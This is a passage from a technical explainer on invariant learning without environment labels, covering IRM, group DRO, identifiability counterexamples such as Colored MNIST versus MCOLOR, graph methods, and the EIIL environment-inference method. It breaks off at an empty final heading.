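# Learning invariant predictors without environment labels

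## What is an invariant predictor, and why would environment labels be missing?

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to train models that keep working when the conditions behind the training data change. An ordinary classifier uses any feature that helps predict the label, including features that help only because of how people assembled the dataset. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label stays the same across conditions. The standard methods for training one require a record of which conditions each training example came from. Many datasets lack this record, so since about 2020 researchers have looked for methods that don't need it.

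The usual example, which opens *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most cow pictures come from green pastures and most camel pictures from deserts, so a neural network can reduce its training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The network then fails on a cow standing on a beach, which a person would easily recognize. Such mistakes can be serious. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) describes chest X-ray classifiers from the COVID-19 pandemic, some of which relied on cues such as the patient's age or position and failed in new hospitals.

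### Environments, pooled data and two kinds of feature

An environment is a condition under which part of the data was collected, such as a particular hospital, country, year or make of camera. Each environment e has its own joint distribution Pᵉ(X, Y) of inputs and labels. In the cow example, one environment might be a country where 80% of cows stand on grass, and another a country where 90% do. The background helps predict the label in both countries, but by different amounts, and in a third country it might not help at all. This makes the background a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes between environments. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every country.

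Now merge the two countries' pictures into one file and drop the column that gave the country. The result is pooled data, with distribution

P(X, Y) = Σₑ αₑ Pᵉ(X, Y),

where αₑ is the share of examples from environment e. With equal shares, 85% of the cows stand on grass, and the single figure carries no trace of the two behind it. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on this pool. If the background lowers the average loss, a model trained by ERM will use the background.

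A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates this. Let X₁ be a normal variable with variance σ², let Y equal X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is then a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. There are two training environments, with σ² equal to 10 in the first and 20 in the second. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), or 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. This joint regression fits the training data better because X₂ equals Y plus relatively little noise. But if X₂ is set to one million in a new environment, Y does not change, while the joint regression predicts a value above 900,000.

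Because causes and effects behave so differently here, some researchers build causation into the definition. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) note in *ZIN* that the field has no agreed definition of "invariant feature". They choose the direct causes of the label Y, because the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that doesn't act on Y itself. The looser definition, which requires only that a feature have the same relation to the label in every environment considered, needs no causal graph, but which features qualify depends heavily on the choice of environments.

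### The invariance condition and IRM

Write Φ(x) for a representation of the input, meaning whatever the model extracts from x before it makes its decision. The representation is invariant if

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

for every value h and every pair of environments e₁ and e₂. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, call this the environment invariance constraint. In words: gather all the examples that look the same to the model, and their average label must not depend on where they came from. In the regression problem X₁ passes, because the expected value of Y given X₁ is X₁ itself at either noise level. X₂ fails, though narrowly. The expected value of Y is 0.952 times X₂ in one environment and 0.976 times X₂ in the other, and that small difference is all the evidence against X₂ that the training data contain.

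The condition alone is not enough. A representation that maps every input to the same value is useless, but it satisfies the condition whenever the average label is equal across environments. So a training method also has to optimize for accuracy.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment at once, and among such representations for the one with the lowest total loss. Solving that exactly means running one optimization inside another, so the practical version swaps the constraint for a penalty:

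minimize over Φ: Σₑ ( Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ), with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, w is a dummy multiplier on the model's output, and λ sets the weight of the invariance penalty against accuracy. If scaling the output slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is nonzero and the penalty grows. A model that relies on a spurious feature tends to be overconfident in environments where the feature is weak and underconfident where it is strong, so no single scaling corrects its output in both.

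Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to test IRM, has become the field's standard toy problem. They started with MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. They then flipped each label with probability 25%, so the digit's shape agrees with the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green, with the colour agreeing with the final label at a rate that varies by environment.

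| Agreement with the label | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but its correlation with the label reverses at test. A network trained by ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test, far below chance. IRM, which was given the environment labels, reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network given only grey images, which could not use colour, reached 73.0% at test, close to the 75% ceiling for any model that uses shape alone. ERM fails here because label noise makes shape the weaker predictor in training. In experiments in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023), ERM did well once fewer than 10% of the labels were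 flipped, since shape was then the better predictor even in training. In other datasets, the spurious feature need not be the stronger one.

### Group DRO, Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

A second family of methods drops the invariance condition and works on the examples where a model does worst. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) starts from groups, where a group is a subset of the examples defined by a class label together with an attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train the model parameters θ to

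minimize over θ: max over g of E[ ℓ(θ; (x, y)) ], with (x, y) drawn from group g.

The formula is meant to produce a model that does well on any mixture of the groups. A worst-case mixture can consist entirely of the group with the highest loss, so minimizing the highest group loss is enough. Training requires knowing the group of every example, but the trained model can make predictions without group labels.

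Their Waterbirds dataset is a constructed version of the cow problem. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Real datasets rarely include a balanced validation set, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, and building this one required knowing the backgrounds.

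A model could misclassify all 56 of those images and still get 98.8% of the training set right, so average accuracy gives almost no warning of the problem. Researchers instead report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest test accuracy among the groups. ERM on Waterbirds scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The gap also appears in datasets that aren't made of composite images. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognize blond hair and the rare group is blond men, ERM scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

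Group labels did not close the gap at first. A large network can fit every training image, including the rare ones, and once the training loss is near zero for all groups, group DRO has no worse-off group to improve. Trained this way, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, so that the network could no longer fit every image, its accuracy rose to 86.0%, while ERM with early stopping fell to 6.7%. The results differ because a regularized network must get some training examples wrong, and the training objective affects which ones.

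### Two kinds of label and two kinds of shift

Creager and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "environment" and "group" interchangeably. This is harmless for many purposes, but an environment normally contains both classes, while a Waterbirds group contains only one. The average label in such a group is therefore the same whatever representation is chosen, so it makes no sense to compare a group of waterbirds with a group of landbirds through the invariance condition. Pezeshki and colleagues connect the two notions by defining one group for each combination of label and environment, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups.

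The distinction matters most when deciding which changes at test time a predictor should handle. In Waterbirds, every kind of test image already occurs in training and only the proportions change. Group DRO suits this kind of change, called subpopulation shift. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted IRM to meet a more ambitious goal, good performance in unsampled environments. In their regression problem, minimizing the worst loss over the two training environments produces a predictor that works for noise levels between the two, while IRM's predictor also works outside that range. Pezeshki and colleagues call the more ambitious goal daunting and note that prior work often addresses only subpopulation shift.

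Whether a test environment is a mixture of the training groups depends partly on how the data is divided. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so no mixture of the two can match the test environment, where the figure is 10%. But dividing the same training images into four groups by colour and label makes the test set a new mixture of those groups. A finer partition can therefore turn an unseen environment into a change of proportions, which is one reason to look for good partitions even when one is already available.

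### Why the labels are missing

Sagawa and colleagues knew the background of every bird because they had added the backgrounds themselves. In other datasets, this kind of information is often lost or never existed. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* that people assemble modern datasets by merging data from several sources without recording the source. Sometimes the loss is deliberate. The original NIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This is sound practice for ordinary training but, as Arjovsky and colleagues complain, it also discards the evidence of what is stable across writers.

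Privacy is another obstacle. If the relevant attribute is a patient's or borrower's ethnicity, the organization that holds the data may have no right to collect it. Creager and colleagues note that such attributes can be hard to define even when collecting them is allowed. Pezeshki and colleagues object that annotating data after the fact costs money and introduces the annotators' own biases.

A deeper problem is that annotators must know what to label. Someone who asks for background labels, for example, must already suspect that the model relies on the background. Lin and colleagues stress that the spurious features in a dataset may be unknown in advance. Pezeshki and colleagues add that people may be unable to see the pattern that misleads a network, and that different models are misled by different patterns. On that view, even careful human labels could mark the wrong features for a given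 model.

Even when a dataset has plenty of metadata, it may be unclear which variables should define the environments. A medical image, for example, may come with a hospital, a department and a device number. Splitting the dataset at random gives two halves with the same distribution, so an invariant learner can learn nothing from the split. Splitting it on an arbitrary variable produces differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that this can also create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the learner is supposed to find.

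Even genuine environment labels can be too coarse. Liu and colleagues show this with photographs of cats and dogs that also vary in background (water or grass) and photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). In the first training environment, 90% of the cats are in water and signed by Irma, and the other 10% are on grass and signed by Eric. The dogs are the reverse. The second environment swaps the signatures but keeps the backgrounds the same. A picture signed by Irma therefore shows a cat 90% of the time in the first environment and 10% in the second, so the invariance condition rules out the signature. It doesn't rule out the background, because a picture with water shows a cat 90% of the time in both. But each environment is a mixture of two others, one in which water always means cat and one in which it always means dog. If the labels had separated these, the invariance condition would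 have ruled out the background too.

Without any environment records, the learner has only a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from the mixture Σₑ αₑ Pᵉ(X, Y). It does not know which environment each pair came from or the shares αₑ, and usually does not know how many environments there were. It must still find a representation that satisfies the invariance condition across the environments in the mixture. Lin and colleagues prove that this is impossible without some further assumption or information.

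## Can invariant features be identified from pooled data alone?

Invariant features generally cannot be identified from pooled data alone, however large the pool is. Lin and colleagues prove this by showing that two causal processes with different invariant features can produce exactly the same pooled distribution. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it. More examples improve the estimate of that distribution, but they don't help identify a quantity that the distribution doesn't determine.

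### Two processes, one distribution

The example in Lin and colleagues' proof has a binary label Y and two binary features, X₁ and X₂. The data come from two environments of equal size. In the pooled data, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time.

In process A, X₁ is the invariant feature. X₁ is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X₁ with probability 75% in both environments. X₂ then copies Y with probability 80% in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. This is Colored MNIST, with the digit's shape as X₁ and its colour as X₂.

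In process B, X₂ is the invariant feature. X₂ is the coin toss, and Y copies X₂ with probability 85% in both environments. X₁ copies Y with probability 80% in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

Within each environment of either process, whether X₁ matches the label is independent of whether X₂ does. The probability of each combination is therefore a product, and the pooled probability is the average of this product over the two environments.

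| | Both match Y | Only X₁ matches | Only X₂ matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, environment 1 | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.6000 | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.1500 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.2000 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.0500 |
| A, environment 2 | 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.6750 | 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.0750 | 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.2250 | 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0250 |
| **A, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| B, environment 1 | 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.6800 | 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.1200 | 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.1700 | 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.0300 |
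| B, environment 2 | 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.5950 | 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.1050 | 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.2550 | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.0450 |
| **B, pooled** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

The two pooled rows are identical. Since both class labels are equally common and the processes treat them symmetrically, these four numbers describe the whole distribution. Anyone with the environment labels could tell A from B by checking which feature's match rate stays fixed. Without them, a learning algorithm receives the same data in both cases and returns the same model, which is wrong for at least one of them.

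Suppose that at test time the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, as in Colored MNIST. A model that follows X₁ is then 75% accurate if the data came from A and 10% accurate if they came from B. A model that follows X₂ is 10% accurate under A and 85% accurate under B. Choosing between the two models at random gives an average accuracy of 42.5% under A and 47.5% under B, both worse than guessing the label at random.

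The pooled data don't even show that there were two environments. The first entry, 0.6375, equals 0.75 × 0.85, and the other three entries factor the same way, so a single environment with fixed match rates of 75% and 85% would produce the same data.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 extends the example to other distributions. Let X_v be the invariant features and X_s the spurious features in data from multiple environments, with P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0. The theorem states that there are alternative invariant and spurious features, X_v′ and X_s′, such that

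- X_v′ differs from X_v and includes at least some of the features in X_s, and
- X_v′ and X_s′, together with some noise variables, generate the same joint distribution P(X, Y).

The proof builds the alternative explicitly. Take the case of one invariant feature, and let the old spurious features play the part of the new invariant ones, so X_v′ = X_s. Draw a noise variable η₁ uniformly between 0 and 1, and set Y′ = F⁻¹(η₁), where F is the cumulative distribution function of Y given X_s. Passing a uniform random number through an inverse cumulative distribution function is a standard way to sample from a distribution, so Y′ now depends on X_v′ exactly as Y depended on X_s. Next, use a second uniform noise variable, η₂, to draw X_s′ from the distribution of X_v given Y and X_s. Multiplying the three steps gives

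P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y),

which is the original distribution. If there are several invariant features, the proof moves only one of them into the spurious set and moves all of X_s into the invariant set.

The proof gives one causal model for the whole pool and, unlike the two-process example, does not divide the pool into environments. But this is easy to do by putting every example with η₂ below one half in one environment and the rest in another. The relation of Y′ to X_v′ is the same in both because η₂ plays no part in generating Y′, while the relation of X_s′ to the label will generally differ.

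The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for every causal process, but it doesn't show that invariant features can never be identified without environment labels. The alternative process may use any functions and any noise, however implausible. In the cow example, the pasture would determine the label, and the label would determine the animal's shape. A person would immediately reject that account, using knowledge that isn't in the images and labels. If the learner can restrict the class of processes in advance, the alternative may fall outside the class, and the invariant features may become identifiable.

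### Causal direction and disentangled representations

Lin and colleagues compare their result to older ones about causal discovery, independent component analysis and disentangled representations. The link to causal discovery is close. Any joint distribution of two variables A and B factors both ways:

P(A) · P(B | A) = P(B) · P(A | B).

A table of altitudes and temperatures can therefore come from a process that draws either the altitude or the temperature first. Theorem 1 uses the same reversal, with the label in the middle. This ambiguity remains the starting point for current work. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) opens by observing that a single observational distribution generally can't separate the causal predictors of a response from variables that are merely associated with it.

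A disentangled representation is one in which each coordinate tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's size or its brightness. Suppose these two factors, a and b, are independent standard normal variables. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are too, so a learner that sees only the resulting images cannot tell whether the factors are size and brightness or two blends of them. Independent component analysis, which tries to separate mixed signals into independent sources, has the same ambiguity. Researchers in these fields have responded by adding assumptions, often strong ones. For continuous latent causes, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) lists linear causal relations and perfect interventions on single variables as typical requirements.

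### Colored MNIST with the roles exchanged

Lin and colleagues also tested the problem on real networks, using MCOLOR, a variant of Colored MNIST they built to follow process B. The label depends on the colour, and the digit's shape is the spurious feature. At test time the shape matches the label only 10% of the time.

The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of ERM, IRM and two methods that don't use environment labels, EIIL and LfF. EIIL (Creager et al.) infers environments from what a biased first model relies on. LfF (learning from failure) trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that a biased first network gets wrong.

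| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST (shape is invariant) | MCOLOR (colour is invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature only | None | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| IRM | Given | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM | None | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | None | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF | None | 21.2 | 74.2 |

Every method without environment labels did well on one dataset and badly on the other. ERM's scores are close to those of a model that follows colour alone, which would get 10% on Colored MNIST and 85% on MCOLOR. EIIL's are fairly close to those of a model that follows shape alone, which would get 75% and 10%. ERM scored 80.1% on MCOLOR by luck, because colour is the stronger feature in both pools and happens to be the invariant one in MCOLOR. EIIL's 67.2% on Colored MNIST, slightly better than IRM's score, was lucky in the same way.

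The training accuracies fit this explanation. ERM reached 86.4% on Colored MNIST and 86.3% on MCOLOR, LfF 76.7% and 76.6%, and EIIL 72.5% and 74.0%. The pooled data have the same distribution in both datasets, so these methods should behave similarly on both. IRM's training accuracy rose from 71.4% on Colored MNIST to 84.9% on MCOLOR because the environment labels led it to use a different feature.

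### How much environment labels are worth

Environment labels also make a large difference in theory. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) shows that data from a base environment and two auxiliary environments can identify the causal graph of a nonlinear model. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) states the result for any model whose graph has no cycles and whose noise terms map one-to-one onto the observed variables. By contrast, independent component analysis with a general mixing function usually needs a number of environments proportional to the number of sources.

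Labels help only if the environments differ in ways that separate invariant features from spurious ones. A simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) has two features and 200 examples per environment. With two environments, both the first feature alone and the pair passed as invariant. Adding a third environment ruled out the pair. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives general conditions: leaving out a truly invariant predictor must break invariance, adding a spurious one must create differences between environments, and spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for a missing invariant one.

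*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much environments differ, for a linear model with normally distributed data. The parameter γ measures how far the average values of the spurious features shift between environments when the invariant features are held fixed. If γ is zero, the invariant features can be unidentifiable even with unlimited labelled data. When the environments shift the spurious features in enough different directions, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ² in one of the settings analysed, so halving γ quadruples the data required. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. For the same reason, an inferred split into environments may be of little use, even if it is accurate, when the spurious correlation barely changes between them.

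Computation can also be an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two labelled environments, in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm would. This is a worst-case result, and it relies on the unproven assumption that a certain sparse-recovery task is computationally hard.

### The same result for graphs

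The problem also arises in classifying molecules and other graphs. The invariant feature is a subgraph, such as a functional group that makes a molecule bind to a target, and the spurious feature is another subgraph that often occurs beside it. Environment labels are hard to obtain for graphs, so researchers commonly infer them or generate artificial environments. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* that neither practice can work without further assumptions.

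Their model, a "two-piece graph", joins an invariant piece to a spurious piece. The invariant piece disagrees with the label with probability α in every environment, and the spurious piece disagrees with probability β, which varies. If α = 0.2 and β is 0.1 in one environment and 0.3 in another of the same size, both pieces disagree with the label 20% of the time in the pooled data, and swapping them leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. The proof in their appendix doesn't require the two average rates to be equal. It pairs a dataset in which α is fixed and β varies with one in which β is fixed and α varies, and each piece has the same average rate in both datasets. Lin and colleagues' example has the same structure, with average error rates of 25% and 15%.

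Generating new environments can build an early mistake about which features are invariant into the training data. Some methods split each graph into an estimated invariant piece and an estimated spurious piece, then attach the first to spurious pieces from other graphs while keeping its label. Suppose the true invariant piece predicts the label with 25% error and the spurious piece with 15% error in the pooled data. If the method confuses the two, the spurious piece's error stays at 15% in the recombined graphs, but the invariant piece's error rises to 50%, so it no longer predicts the label.

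Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to restore identifiability. Variation sufficiency requires that every spurious subgraph's relation to the label differ between at least two training environments, while the invariant subgraph's relation stays the same. Without this, learning would be impossible even if the environments were labelled. Variation consistency requires that the invariant and spurious parts not be equally informative about the label in any training environment. Formally, H(C | Y) ≠ H(S | Y), where H is conditional entropy and C and S are the hidden variables behind the two subgraphs. The idea is that the same correlation should be stronger in every environment, so that it remains stronger when the environments are mixed.

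Chen and colleagues write that variation consistency also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. This is doubtful, because both processes in the counterexample satisfy the assumption as stated, yet they produce identical pooled data. In process A, the invariant feature has an error rate of 25% and the spurious one 20% or 10%. In process B, the invariant feature has an error rate of 15% and the spurious one 20% or 30%. Within each process, the two rates are never equal and their order never changes. The guarantee for Chen and colleagues' method, GALA, seems to also require that the training graphs fall into two subsets between which the spurious correlation changes in a suitable way. In Lin and colleagues' example, checking this would require knowing which feature is spurious.

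GALA performed well in its paper's experiments. It uses the errors of an assistant model to form the two subsets, then looks for the subgraph that graphs of the same class share across them. On a synthetic dataset with correlation strengths of 0.7 for the invariant piece and 0.9 for the spurious piece, GALA reached 72.5% test accuracy, compared with 42.7% for ERM and 78.4% for the oracle. Two methods that infer environment labels, GIL and MoleOOD, did worse than ERM, at 40.1% and 34.8%. When the invariant piece was stronger, at 0.8 against 0.6, GALA reached 84.3% and ERM 77.3%. But the four synthetic datasets have invariant and spurious strengths of (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, 0.7), (0.8, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.9). No two of them have the same strengths with the roles swapped, so the experiments don't include the kind of test that MCOLOR provides.

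### Assumptions that restore identifiability

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) offers a clearer way around the impossibility result in Theorem 1. Its method, TIVA, looks for input features that are statistically independent of the label and uses them to divide the data into environments. In animal photographs, for example, brightness might qualify if it were independent of the species but affected how strongly the background correlated with the species.

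The argument needs two assumptions about the causal graph. The Markov property means that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. Faithfulness means that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph, rather than influences that happen to cancel exactly. If brightness is independent of the label, it can't be an effect of the label, because under faithfulness the two would then be correlated. By the Markov property, brightness is also independent of the label given the label's direct causes, which are the invariant features. Dividing the data by brightness therefore can't change the relation between the invariant features and the label. Tan and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, their procedure finds all the invariant features if the division changes every spurious feature's relation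 to the label.

By Theorem 1, there is still an alternative process in which the background is invariant. But in that process, brightness would have to be a cause or an effect of the label despite being uncorrelated with it, which is impossible under faithfulness. Faithfulness is an assumption about the world that can't be confirmed from the pooled data. Also, not every dataset contains a suitable feature. The two-feature example has none, because both features are correlated with the label.

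Assumptions about the shape of each environment's distribution can also help. Data pooled from several environments follow a mixture distribution, and statisticians have tried to separate mixtures into their components since Karl Pearson analysed crab measurements in 1894 (*Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, 2026). Pearson modelled the measurements as a mixture of two normal distributions, which suggested two hidden subpopulations. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* cites a 1968 result by Yakowitz and Spragins on families of distributions, including the normal, for which the number of components, their weights and their distributions can all be recovered from the mixture.

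Knowing the form of each environment's distribution can help, as in the regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues. In each of its two environments, the variables X₁, X₂ and Y are jointly normal. A learner who knew this could recover both distributions with enough pooled data. It would find that the regression coefficient of Y on X₁ is 1 in both environments while the coefficient on X₂ changes slightly, and would choose X₁. The alternative process from Theorem 1 still fits the pooled data, but it can't be divided into normal environments in which X₂ is invariant. The same approach doesn't work for binary features, because coins that match the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two environments produce the same pooled data as coins that match it 70% and 100% of the time.

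Recovering the components of a mixture doesn't show what they represent. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* notes that a mixture produced by several causally related hidden variables could equally have come from one hidden variable with many values, so identifying the mixture is not enough to reveal the causal structure. In invariant learning, the components might also correspond to the classes themselves, or to breeds of cow, rather than to the conditions under which the data were collected.

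Mameche, Kalofolias and Vreeken (2025), in *Causal Mixture Models*, are more optimistic about learning from data with hidden groups. For example, an observational study might include some participants who respond to a drug and others who are resistant, with no record of who is which. In their model, each variable's causal mechanism depends on hidden group membership, and different sets of variables can have different groupings. Their algorithm infers the causal graph, the number of groups and each participant's membership from the mixed data. In their experiments, mixing sometimes made it easier to distinguish causes from effects. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because they restrict the class of models, but it suggests that unlabelled heterogeneity can be useful evidence when that class is narrow enough.

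Most methods for pooled data rely on unstated restrictions. Lin and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues' heterogeneous risk minimization is based on the assumption that spurious features differ more between clusters of examples than causal features do. EIIL and LfF are based on the assumption that the first model relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature. This holds for Colored MNIST, where the first model learns colour, the spurious feature. The first model also learns colour on MCOLOR, but EIIL then discards colour when it should keep it.

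## How can environments be found from what a biased model relies on?

A model that relies on a spurious feature makes most of its mistakes where that feature disagrees with the label, so its predictions can help divide the data into environments. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains an ordinary model, searches for the division of the training data under which that model looks least invariant, and gives that division to a standard invariant learner in place of the missing environment labels. Creager later presented the method as a way to exploit the shortcuts that ERM tends to learn.

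### The method step by step

EIIL starts by training a reference model Φ̃, usually with ERM on the pooled data, and freezing its weights.

It then gives every training example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e. Creager and colleagues used two environments, so the search has one free number per example, which starts at a random value. The loss in environment e becomes a weighted sum,

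R̃ᵉ(Φ, q) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where N is the number of examples and ℓ is the loss on one example. With the reference model fixed, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent to

maximize over q: Σₑ ‖∇w R̃ᵉ(w · Φ̃, q)‖, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

This is a soft version of IRM's penalty. This step keeps the model fixed and searches for environments that make the penalty high, whereas IRM searches for a model that makes it low in given environments. The search ignores the average loss, which IRM also minimizes. Finally, the algorithm samples one environment for each example from that example's probabilities.

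Finally, EIIL trains a new model from scratch on the two inferred environments, using IRM, group DRO or any other method that needs environment labels. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but found no benefit. The search can take little time compared with training a large network. On Waterbirds, the whole procedure took 4.737 hours, against 4.716 for group DRO alone.

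### A worked example on Colored MNIST

In the pooled Colored MNIST data, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images. Only shape matches in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A reference model that predicts from colour alone is right on 85% of the images. The table shows the result of putting the images it gets right in one environment and the other 15% in a second, and the result of making the same split with a model that uses shape instead.

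| Images divided by | Environment | Share of data | Colour matches label | Shape matches label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour agrees | 85% | 100% | 0.6375 / 0.85 = 75% |
| Colour | Colour disagrees | 15% | 0% | 0.1125 / 0.15 = 75% |
| Shape | Shape agrees | 75% | 0.6375 / 0.75 = 85% | 100% |
| Shape | Shape disagrees | 25% | 0.2125 / 0.25 = 85% | 0% |

Inferred environments can be more useful to an invariant learner than the original ones. Dividing the images by whether their colour matches their label, for example, gives a much stronger signal. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one original environment and 90% in the other, so for images of one colour, the average label differs by only 0.1 between the two environments. After the division, it differs by 1, the largest difference possible.

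Proposition 1 of Creager and colleagues states this for any binary spurious feature z. If the reference model relies solely on z, then the environments

e₁ = {examples with y = z} and e₂ = {examples with y ≠ z}

violate the invariance condition as much as any two environments can. The proof takes one line for each value of z. Among examples with z = 1, the label is always 1 in e₁ and always 0 in e₂. Among examples with z = 0 it is the other way round, so the average labels differ by 1 in both cases.

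The division must also leave the invariant feature's relation to the label unchanged, which Proposition 1 alone does not guarantee. The condition holds in Colored MNIST because colour and shape mismatch the label independently, and colour does so equally often in both classes. It would fail if colour matched 95% of the images labelled 1 and 75% of those labelled 0, even though the overall match would still be 85%. Most images in the "disagrees" environment would then have label 0. Among images whose shape indicates a 1, the share labelled 1 would be 79% in one environment and 38% in the other, so shape would look spurious too. Waterbirds avoids this problem by construction, because about 5% of each kind of bird appears on the wrong background. A perfect division by background agreement therefore leaves 23% waterbirds in both environments.

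In the last two rows of the table, the reference model relies on shape. Shape now appears completely unstable, while colour looks invariant because it matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. An invariant learner would discard shape and keep colour, which matches the label only 10% of the time at test. EIIL made the corresponding mistake on MCOLOR, where colour is the invariant feature.

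### Dividing the data by label

Even with the right reference model, divisions other than the one in Proposition 1 can also violate the invariance condition as much as possible. Creager and colleagues show this with a simpler version of their search, which sorts the examples into bins by the reference model's output. Within each bin, it puts the examples labelled 1 in one environment and those labelled 0 in the other. In every bin, the average label is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, which is the largest difference possible.

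A colour-only model has two bins, red and green, so the procedure can divide the examples in two ways, ignoring which environment gets which name. Suppose red usually goes with label 1. Grouping the red 1s with the green 0s divides the examples by whether their colour matches its usual label. Grouping the red 1s with the green 1s divides them by label. The two divisions are equally good by the measure used in Proposition 1, and with B bins there are 2^(B−1) equally good divisions.

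Dividing the images by label is useless for finding an invariant feature. Every image in one environment has label 1 and every image in the other has label 0, whatever its shape or colour, so shape violates the invariance condition as badly as colour does. Even a representation that maps all images to the same value violates it, because the average label differs between the environments.

Lin and colleagues turn this into a general objection. In their framework, a function ρ assigns examples to environments on the basis of some information Z, and the method looks for the assignment with the largest invariance penalty. For this to be safe, every available ρ must satisfy

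H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v),

where X_v are the invariant features and H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label. In other words, the environment must not help predict the label for someone who already knows the invariant features. Corollary 1 of Lin and colleagues states that the condition fails if Z includes the label or identifies each example individually, because some ρ then reveals the label. In Colored MNIST, the right-hand side is 0.81 bits when X_v is the digit's shape, and dividing by label reduces the left-hand side to zero. Lin and colleagues name EIIL as an instance, since it assigns each example freely.

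They tested the corollary in a simulation where the strength of the spurious correlation varied with location. When ρ used the location, their method reached 77.3% accuracy in the worst test environment. When ρ used the inputs and labels, it reached 58.9%, almost the same as EIIL's 58.7% on the same data. When ρ used the inputs alone, accuracy fell to 26.0%. The inputs still carry information about the label because they include spurious features, which are effects of the label.

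### Why the search often finds a useful division

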